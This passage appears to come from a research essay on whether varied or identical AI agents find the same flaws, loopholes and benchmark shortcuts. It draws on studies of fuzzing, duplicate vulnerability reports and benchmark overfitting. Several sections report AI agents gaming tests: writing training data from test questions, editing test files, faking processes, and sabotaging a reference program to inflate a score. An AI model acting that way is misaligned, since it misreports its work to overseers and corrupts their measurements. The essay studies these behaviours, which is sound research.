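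Fuzzing allows a cleaner test. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and different fuzzers choose inputs differently. EnFuzz (2019) ran several deliberately different fuzzers together and gave the group the same computing resources as each fuzzer had alone. The group reached more of the code and found more bugs than any single fuzzer. The fuzzers also shared inputs that had reached new code, so part of the gain came from cooperation.

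In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven teams entered automated systems that searched real software for flaws planted by the organisers. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 43, and all seven teams together found 54. The other six systems, each with its own budget, therefore added about a quarter to the winner's total. This is a modest gain for the extra effort, and much smaller than Echo's counts would suggest, perhaps because the best system was already strong and the organisers had chosen flaws they expected someone to find.

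### Two mixed agents against sixteen identical ones

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage for variety. They had groups of 2 to 16 agents answer questions from seven benchmarks on mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Each agent ran on one of three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some groups, agents also had different personas, which are instructions such as "You are a careful logician".

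With voting, 16 identical agents answered 65.3% of questions correctly, and two agents that differed in both model and persona answered 67.7%. With debate, the figures were 65.5% and 67.9%. Groups whose agents differed only in model needed four agents to overtake the 16 identical ones. Groups whose agents differed only in persona needed eight with voting and twelve with debate. Sellers who run the same model with different instructions may therefore behave much more like copies than like different types.

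The baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. The score for identical agents is an average over three groups, one for each model, so 16 copies of the best model may well have beaten the mixed pair. This can matter a lot. On HoF-Bench, the mixed group's lead over the average uniform group was about three times its lead over the best one.

Yang and colleagues explain the result with "effective channels", meaning sources of information that do not repeat one another. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way provide one effective channel, and two that reason quite differently provide two. If H is the uncertainty about the answer at the start, K the number of effective channels and α the chance that a new channel supplies missing evidence, then in their model the group recovers on average at least

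H · (1 − e^(−αK))

of the information it needs. Adding copies hardly raises K, so the group stops improving. Adding different agents raises K, although each new channel contributes less than the one before.

To estimate K without knowing the right answers, they convert each agent's output into a vector that represents its meaning and calculate how many independent directions the vectors span. For two agents whose outputs have cosine similarity c, the estimate is 2^h, where h is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + c)/2. The estimate is one channel for identical outputs (c = 1), 1.22 for a similarity of 0.9, and two for unrelated outputs (c = 0).

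On a benchmark of science questions, mixing both models and personas raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.52 and accuracy under voting from 81.3% to 87.5%. But the estimate poorly predicts which differences improve accuracy. Personas alone raised the estimate by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, whereas different models raised the estimate by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas may change how an agent words its answers more than what it can work out.

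The experiment also measures answers to questions. Extra copies of a model mostly repeat its usual answer in a vote, but they stay useful for longer in a search for loopholes, where one success is enough. The large gain from repeated passes in HoF-Bench confirms this. The result of two against 16 should therefore not be carried over to marketplaces.

### Do different models find different shortcuts?

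There is less evidence from metrics themselves. Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 record how AI models cheat on benchmarks and training tasks, but none reports how often two models find the same shortcut in the same task. Their results suggest that models tend to cheat in different ways but share the most obvious tricks.

Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Open-Endedness Bench*. They analysed 91 runs in which an agent had ten hours to train a small language model for a benchmark, and counted each time the agent broke the rules to raise its score. Rule-breaking depended most on the opportunity the benchmark gave the agent. They flagged 10 of 14 runs on a benchmark that tests whether models can call software functions, but none of 15 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

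They then sorted 36 cases of cheating by six models according to which rule the agent broke. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 accounted for 28 cases, and in 26 of these the agent had written training data based on the test questions. Two GPT models cheated only four times between them, three times by rerunning the same recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result. Claude Fable 5 cheated in the most varied ways, including tuning its model to the test's answer format. A population of the first three models would have come from three companies but relied almost entirely on one exploit. Adding a GPT model would probably have added a second exploit.

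The same pattern appears in an older generation of models. Thaman sorted exploits into six categories and listed the main categories for each model. Four of the five models that cheated most often, o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the same two: tampering with the evaluation, and skipping required steps or faking their results. Most of the models that rarely cheated mainly read answers from files they were not supposed to use. These categories are broad, so two models that both tamper with an evaluation may do it in quite different ways.

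*EvilGenie* (2025) found clearer differences between three coding agents. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or changed the file containing the tests, while Claude Sonnet 4 was far more likely to submit a heuristic instead of a proper solution. All three gamed the tests in some way, so finding a first exploit did not require a mixed group, though the three together produced a wider range of exploits than any one alone.

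If a shortcut is easy to see, variety matters even less. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted one shortcut in each of three data-analysis tasks and tested seven models. Every model cheated, in 21% to 76% of its runs. The most popular shortcut let agents look up a user's or device's earlier results instead of predicting new ones, and 82.5% of the judgements for that task were of cheating. Almost any population would find such a shortcut quickly. But some models may not use even a planted shortcut. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, two of five models never cheated, so adding them to a population would have added no exploits there.

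Real tasks often contain several shortcuts, which gives different agents more room to find different ones. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three frontier models to pass the automatic checks on 1,968 computer tasks without doing the work, and found 323 tasks where this was possible. One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed it in three ways, and blocking any one would have left the other two open: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display software, and replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

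The records needed to measure overlap already exist. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published 3,632 successful exploits from the same project, covering 331 tasks, and tested each of the three models on at least 313 of those tasks. They count the exploits by model and by broad category, but not how many any two models shared. They suspect that the models have different styles, because an automated monitor given only the agents' actions recognised GPT-5.4's exploits more reliably than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Comparing the exploits task by task, with equal numbers of attempts, would show how much a second model adds.

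It would also have to account for what each agent knows about the score. In one task that Zhong and colleagues studied, the score is a reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program. An agent that could read the scoring code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Agents with access to the scoring code used this trick twice, while agents without access did not use it in any of 49 attempts. Two sellers that run the same model may therefore find different loopholes if only one of them knows how the marketplace calculates its ratings.

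## How often do copies of one AI model find the same flaw?

Copies of one AI model find the same obvious flaws nearly every time, but their other findings vary a good deal. Maintainers of large software projects now receive many duplicate reports from people using AI tools. This doesn't prove that the tools all find the same things, because duplicates also become more common when more people search, and people were finding the same flaws as each other long before AI tools existed.

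### How often people find the same flaw

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. Governments want to know how often different parties find the same flaw, because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret takes a bigger risk if somebody else is likely to find it.

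The lower of two estimates from 2017 comes from Ablon's RAND Corporation report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which describes 207 exploits that a private research group gathered between 2002 and 2016. The RAND researchers split this period into intervals and measured the share of the group's secret flaws that outsiders found and made public in each. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

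Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate. Of 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, most of them serious, 12.7% had been found by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but the records there were patchy and credited Heartbleed to Mehta alone.

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. In July, Herr and colleagues had published higher figures, with a yearly rate that reached 19.6% in 2016. They then found that some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were cases where one person, or Google's automated testing system, had reported the same bug twice. In the revised data, no yearly rate exceeds 16.3%.

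The two studies' results still differ because they counted different things. RAND's group had collected flaws useful for attacks, and a second find counted only if it became public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who found the same flaw before a patch came out, so their data probably include more easy-to-find flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told them that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. After three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, at least ten times RAND's figure.

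Both studies measured the chance that anyone else would find a flaw. Many people look for flaws in Chrome and Android, so the chance that one particular researcher will find what another has found must be much lower. Herr and colleagues also counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties found it with the same automated tool, so some of the human baseline comes from copies of one program.

### Duplicates on the Linux security list

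Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that every day two people were now reporting the same bug, using the same or slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before. He was describing the private mailing list where people have traditionally reported security flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, but the extra reports were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

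Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, gave a similar account on the public mailing list oss-security in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026). He wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, had already argued from such cases that any language model will give a similar result to the next person who asks a similar question, so developers should treat every flaw found by a model as public knowledge.

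In May 2026, Linux creator Linus Torvalds likewise complained that the private list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux ...*). They couldn't see each other's reports, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. The project now asks people to report such bugs publicly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, blames duplicates on the same cause. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list more than two dozen projects with the same flood of reports, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark.

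ROI AI (2026), a company that sells AI analysis, wrote in the oss-security discussion that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence against the maintainers' account of duplicates. Twelve reports would include no duplicates about 28% of the time if one report in ten were a duplicate, but only 3% of the time if one in four were. This suggests that duplicates are a minority of the reports to that project, and the maintainers never denied that.

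### What a count of duplicates can show

More reports produce more duplicates even if the tools are no more alike than before. Suppose that people send in r reports, and that each report is equally likely to concern any of M flaws. Any two reports then match with probability 1/M. Since r reports form r(r − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of matching pairs is

r(r − 1) / (2M).

Tarreau's five to ten reports a day come to about 225 a month, which form 25,200 pairs. If one pair matches each day, 30 pairs match each month, and M is 25,200/30 = 840. This is only an illustration, because Tarreau did not say how many duplicates arrive each day, and real flaws are not equally easy to find.

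The same pool of 840 flaws would have produced almost no duplicates two years earlier. At two or three reports a week, the list received about 11 a month, which form 55 pairs. That gives an expected 0.065 matches a month, or about one every 15 months. Reports have since risen about twentyfold, which raises the number of pairs more than 450-fold. The increase in reports could therefore entirely explain the change from no duplicates to daily ones.

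The illustration also doesn't imply that AI tools repeat each other more than people did. If 225 reports were spread at random over 840 flaws, they would cover about 197 flaws, and about 25 of those (13%) would have more than one report. In the data of Herr and colleagues, 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws had a second report within a month. Their data comes from years when hardly anyone used a language model to search for flaws.

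A few easy flaws can have the same effect as a small pool. If a report concerns flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of matching pairs is

r(r − 1)/2 × (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_M²).

Squaring gives the most often reported flaws far more weight. Suppose eight easy flaws together account for a tenth of all reports, and every other report describes a flaw nobody else has found. Those eight flaws would produce about 31 matching pairs a month, even though nine reports in ten would have no duplicate.

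To separate these explanations, the maintainers would need to know which model found each bug. If two reports from the same model match more often than two reports from different models, the models differ in what they find. Neither Tarreau nor Stenberg gives such figures. Bachmeyer's advice can still be sound, because keeping a bug secret is unsafe if even one other person finds it. But the duplicates don't show that two people who question the same model will usually get the same answer.

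### The same model, five times

Repeated scans of the same code avoid the problem of the crowd. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the security company Snyk had Claude models look for vulnerabilities in ten small web applications. They ran each of five combinations of model and setting five times on every application, with the same prompt. They compared the findings with 44 from Snyk's own conventional scanner, which follows fixed rules and so gives the same result every time.

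| Model and setting | Known flaws found in at least one run | Share of these found in all five runs | Extra findings | Share of these found in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 25 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 26 | 96% | 6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 35 | 74% | 36 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 36 | 81% | 60 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 36 | 81% | 54 | 46% |

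When a model found a known flaw in one run, it usually found it in all five. Summed over the five configurations, 134 of the 158 known flaws that were found at least once, or 84.8%, appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 findings that were not on Snyk's list. Half of these appeared in only one run, and 14% appeared in all five.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A model got credit for a known flaw if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. An extra finding counted as a repeat only if its type, file and line all matched, so the same flaw reported at a slightly different line would count as new. Of all 319 findings, known and extra, about half appeared in every run. That is still far more than the 17% of its own findings that one AI scanner reproduced over three runs in Contrast Security's test.

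The extra findings include both mistakes and real discoveries. In one application, every run reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the flagged function printed the query without running it. In another, every run reported a similar problem that Snyk's scanner had missed, which Tal and colleagues think is probably real. So a finding can be wrong even when every copy reports it.

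The known flaws were also quite easy. Snyk's list contains 17 types of vulnerability, and for eight of them, including command injection and hardcoded passwords, all five configurations found every listed flaw in every run. Different configurations agreed on these flaws as fully as copies of the same one did, so a mixed population would have no advantage in finding them and would waste just as much effort on repeat finds as a uniform one.

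The models differed much more on other types of flaw, such as cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. Claude Opus 4.6 never reported the listed flaws of this type at either setting, while Opus 4.7 and both settings of Sonnet 4.6 reported them in every run. More runs of Opus 4.6 would probably still miss these flaws, but adding a different model from the same company would catch them.

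Variation between runs matters much less in a large population. Even if each copy has only a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, 100 copies will practically never all miss it. One hundred sellers who run the same model may find different loopholes on the first day and still end up with the same list. Evidence from a few small applications and one company's models is not enough to estimate how long that would take on a real marketplace.

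### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies can also resemble one another, so a population that looks mixed may behave more like copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. It uses only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

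Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. If this also holds for loopholes, competing sellers who all upgrade to the strongest models will become more alike in the loopholes they find, even if they buy from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The 20 employers left as many applicants without an interview as five or six independent employers would have. Some employers will have picked the same model by chance, and some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

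*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* compares copies directly with other models and with people. The researchers asked 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

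| Partners | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

All three kinds of pairs faced the same questions, so the most obvious answers were the same for each. The difference between 37% and 58% therefore comes from being copies. Copies that tried to differ still matched 27% of the time, roughly as if they were choosing among fewer than four equally likely answers, while people who tried to differ behaved as if they had more than 25 to choose from.

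Results varied widely between models. When two copies were supposed to differ, they matched 11% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 93% of the time for Gemma 3 27B. Copies matched less often when their output was more random, or when they were told to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Sellers' choice of model may therefore matter more than their instructions if they want to avoid loopholes that other sellers already use. But naming a flower takes no search, and agents that spend days studying a marketplace may come across different things.

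An experiment in programming comes closer to the search for flaws. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. When they ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This was the first major experimental test of the problem that Eckhardt and Lee had described.

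Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They had 23 models, each in one of five agent systems, write the program in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a short acceptance test and were then tested on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

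Most of these joint failures seem to come from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Using a different agent system did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those from different systems. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all of those from OpenAI's Codex, so a population that included Codex would have had no failure common to all its members on these inputs. Ron and colleagues also found that three programs voting failed about a third as often on average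 as a single program. They ran no combination more than once, so the experiment compares different agents, not copies of the same one.

Ghanem (2026) suggests in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models from separate companies might fail together because their developers train them on overlapping public code, which may teach them the same idea of what normal code looks like. Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from vendor names, but leaves it to future experiments to test how well vendor names predict independence.

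### The choice of baseline

All these comparisons depend on how much agreement we would expect from models that are not especially alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a small change in this baseline can remove most of the apparent similarity.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If we know nothing else, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Now suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance on the other half. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on 76% of questions. The extra eight points come from differences in question difficulty, and can appear even if the two models have nothing special in common.

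Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their baseline estimated a difficulty for each combination of question and answer and an ability for each model. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a detailed enough baseline of this general kind can explain any pattern of agreement, so models aren't necessarily independent just because a baseline explains all their agreement.

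The result also depends on which models are compared, because a question's difficulty is judged only by how many of them get it wrong. This makes similarity hardest to measure when almost every model shares it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem alike, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The similarity between OpenAI's models became visible as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions.

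The same objection applies to the 84.8% figure from Snyk's scans, which partly reflects how easy the flaws were. Harder flaws would probably give a lower figure. Comparing copies with different models on the same tasks is more informative, because the tasks are equally hard for both. In the naming games, this comparison gave 58% against 37%. In Snyk's scans, one model always missed some request forgeries that two others always found. But any such comparison depends on which other models are available, as Jo and colleagues point out.

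The reason today's sellers all miss a loophole matters only when a new type of seller joins the marketplace. If the loophole is hard for every kind of agent to find, it will probably stay hidden, but if only the current sellers miss it, the newcomer may find it on the first day. An operator who has watched only copies of one model cannot tell which is true.

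## Do similar competitors wear out a benchmark more slowly?

Similar competitors wear out a benchmark more slowly than varied ones if only luck is inflating their scores. Their similarity doesn't protect the benchmark once they have found a real shortcut.

### A test set as a proxy

Developers want their AI models to do well on data the models have never seen. They can't measure this directly, so they use a test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers that they keep apart from the training data. The share of these questions a model gets right is a proxy for the share it would get right on new questions of the same kind. For a single model, it is a good proxy. If the model's true accuracy is 75% and the test has 10,000 questions, the score will usually be within a percentage point of 75%.

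Choosing the best of many entries makes the proxy less reliable even when nobody cheats. Suppose 100 developers each enter a model with a true accuracy of 75%. Some models will happen to suit the benchmark's questions, and if they all make mistakes independently, the top score will average about 76.1%. On another 10,000 questions, the winner would fall back to about 75%. This gap is a form of overfitting that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It also affects developers who try many prompts for one language model on the same questions and report the best result. In their experiments, correcting for it could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default one.

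### Entries that adapt to earlier scores

Suppose k developers fix their entries before they see any scores, and the test has n questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one entry's score misses its true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k entries misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(log(40k) / (2n)),

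which is of order √(log k / n). For 100 entries and 10,000 questions, ε is about 0.02, or two percentage points. A million entries would only raise it to about three points.

Real developers look at the leaderboard before they build their next model. If entries can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error is of order √(k / n), which is 0.1 in the same example.

A simple example shows how adapting to test scores does so much damage. If someone fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet will score about 51.3%. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answer each question by a majority vote of all 100, the new sheet will score about 53%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. With 10,000 random sheets, the best one would score about 52%, but the majority vote would score about 79%. This only works because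 the sheets differ, since a vote among 100 copies of the same sheet would just reproduce that sheet.

Popular benchmarks have held up far better than this worst case. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) recounts how researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but their ranking hardly changed. The paper attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

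### Why similar entries count as fewer

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proposed that benchmarks last because the competing models resemble one another. They measured the similarity of two models by the probability that both are right or both wrong on a question. Their theorem is the closest existing one to the question of whether diverse or identical populations break a proxy faster.

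The textbook bound adds up each entry's chance of a misleading score, which overstates the total risk when entries are similar, because similar entries usually get lucky scores together. If two models agree on nearly every question and one has not had a lucky score, the other can hardly have had a very lucky one, so it adds little to the total risk.

If the 100 models with 75% accuracy made mistakes independently, any two would agree on 62.5% of questions. If they agree on 85% instead, the correlation between their mistakes is 0.6, so 60% of the variance in their scores comes from luck that they all share. Shared luck moves every score up or down together, so it doesn't help any model pull ahead. The winner's average advantage from luck therefore falls from 1.1 points to about 0.7, the same as it would be among 11 models with independent mistakes.

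Mania and colleagues express the same idea with a similarity cover. This is a set of reference models chosen so that every entry closely resembles two of them, one at least as accurate as the entry and one at most as accurate. "Closely" means that the entry agrees with each on at least a share η of questions. If N is the size of the smallest such set, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within the larger of these two quantities of the true accuracy, provided η is not too close to 1:

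√(2 log(4N/δ) / n) and √(32(1 − η) log(4k/δ) / n).

The first depends on the number of references instead of the number of entries. The second still contains k, but it shrinks as the entries get closer to their references. If thousands of entries are small variations on five designs, N can stay small no matter how many more variations developers submit.

But the constants are large, so in this form the result beats the textbook bound only if entries agree with their references on more than about 98% of questions.

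A second result applies when developers adapt their entries to earlier scores. The references must then cover every entry a developer might submit after any possible series of scores, of which there can be as many as (n + 1)^(k − 1). If a small enough set of references does this, the error falls from order √(k / n) to order √(√k / n), or from 0.1 to about 0.03 in the example. But this would require more than 99% agreement with the references, and the experiments do not show that real developers' entries meet this condition.

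### Sixty-six models on ImageNet

Mania and colleagues tested the premise on 66 ImageNet models, ranging from the early AlexNet to much more accurate designs. On average, two models agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

They then calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. They assumed that the models were fixed in advance and had an accuracy of 75.6%. The ordinary calculation gives 257,397 models. Accounting for the 85% agreement, and computing the probabilities numerically to avoid the loose constants, gives about four times as many.

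The fourfold gain in testable models corresponds to only a small gain in accuracy, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For 257,397 models, the guaranteed margin would fall only from one percentage point to about 0.95. This guarantee uses only the agreement between pairs of models. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that models fail independently on the rest, the number of testable models rises to about 100 million. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't fail independently on the harder images, but think this probably makes the true number even larger.

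Automated searches produce even more similar entries. Mania and colleagues ran a program that looks for good network designs on CIFAR-10 and picked 20 at random. These averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images. With that much similarity, the test set could be used to evaluate about ten times as many models as the ordinary calculation allows. The 20 designs that the program rated highest were slightly more alike, which raised the figure to 12 times as many.

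How quickly models use up a test set depends on how much they agree in total, regardless of whether they agree because the questions are easy or because they had the same training. Jo and colleagues' objection that apparent similarity may only reflect how easy the questions are therefore doesn't apply here.

### Other reasons why benchmarks last

Later experiments also found little accidental overfitting, but not all of them support similarity as the cause. Fregonara and colleagues deliberately chose models' settings on the test set, which textbooks warn against. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, trying 30 random settings at a time. Compared with using separate validation data, this inflated scores by at most 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 1.6 points on a small set of sentence pairs. The top model was the same either way on all five tasks. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches,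 choosing on the test set gained nothing, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. Fregonara and colleagues see this as a small-scale version of Mania's explanation. However, they chose settings at random rather than in response to earlier scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about developers who adapt.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied agents that do adapt. They had a Claude model improve machine-learning programs on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts, and showed it its validation score after each attempt. Its scores on hidden data tracked its validation scores throughout.

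They suggest that good strategies are short. To test this, they condensed what the agent had learned into a note of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh copy that had never seen the validation scores. The copy matched the original's performance to within 5% at 38 of 41 stages. A note that short can hold very little information about the validation set, so the copy had hardly any way to overfit. In another experiment, the agent saw only whether each attempt beat its previous best, and it did just as well.

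This explanation is compatible with Mania's, but it would also apply to a varied population. Ten models, each built from a short recipe, would overfit little even if the recipes had nothing in common. The long life of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that similarity preserves them.

### Leaderboards that reveal more

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose how to weigh several criteria, so many different entries can be the best at something. With k entries and a fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed to track the best score grows like log k, even if entries adapt. Once the number of criteria exceeds some multiple of log k, the number of questions needed grows like √k. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 then requires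 ten times as many questions instead of twice as many. These rates assume that the operator uses the best available method of releasing scores, which can include adding noise.

They also attacked archived data from four language-model benchmarks. Each entry was a "router" that used a random rule to send each question to one of two language models. After submitting thousands of routers, the attacker combined the successful ones by majority vote, as in the trick with the answer sheets. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In 48.5% of trials, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. In the other version, the leaderboard showed a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task. The share of trials with a false winner rose to 95.2%.

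The attack depends on diversity between the two underlying models, because routers can score differently only on questions where those models do. Allouah and Duchi chose pairs with complementary strengths. Two copies that always gave the same answers would have left the attacker with nothing to select. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness, and mention similarity between models as one possible reason it might not.

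A competitor can still gain by picking the best score among identical entries if each one is tested on different questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

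To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two copies of the same model in Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Two copies that always answer the same way must get the same score on a fixed test set, but in Chatbot Arena each copy faced different visitors, so one could beat the other by chance.

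### Are language models similar enough?

Mania's models classified images, but language models are also quite similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

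Kim and colleagues also found two models that might count as almost a single entry, although they knew of no public connection between them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event surprises everyone.

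Mania's premise therefore seems to hold for language models, and may hold more strongly as they improve. But these three studies measure similarity without calculating how many more entries it would let a benchmark take before wearing out. They also compare models that answer questions directly, while Allouah and Duchi's routers show that someone who wants variety can create it from only two models.

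### Luck and shortcuts

All of these bounds compare a score with the score that the same entry would get on new questions of the same kind, marked in the same way. The gap between a score and the goal has a second part as well:

score − goal = (score − expected score on new questions) + (expected score on new questions − goal).

The first part is overfitting, which shrinks as the test gets longer. It also shrinks as the entries become more similar, provided they were chosen without access to the test questions. The second part includes everything agents gain from loopholes. It does not depend on the number of questions, and Mania's theorem does not apply to it.

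Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 programming tasks, and its checking script accepts an empty file, as in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One hundred copies of a model that has found this exploit would all score 100%, both on these tasks and on 10,000 new ones with the same script. The original scores predict the new ones perfectly, so the bound holds, but they don't measure whether the model can program. Every score is wrong in the same direction, and adding more tasks or copies would not reveal the mistake.

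Training for the test can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. The model would probably show the same improvement on new questions from Chatbot Arena's visitors, because it had learned what those visitors like.

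Some deliberate gaming falls into the first part. Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. At all 38 of these stages, fresh copies given a short description of the strategy failed to reproduce the gains. They failed at only six of the other 64.

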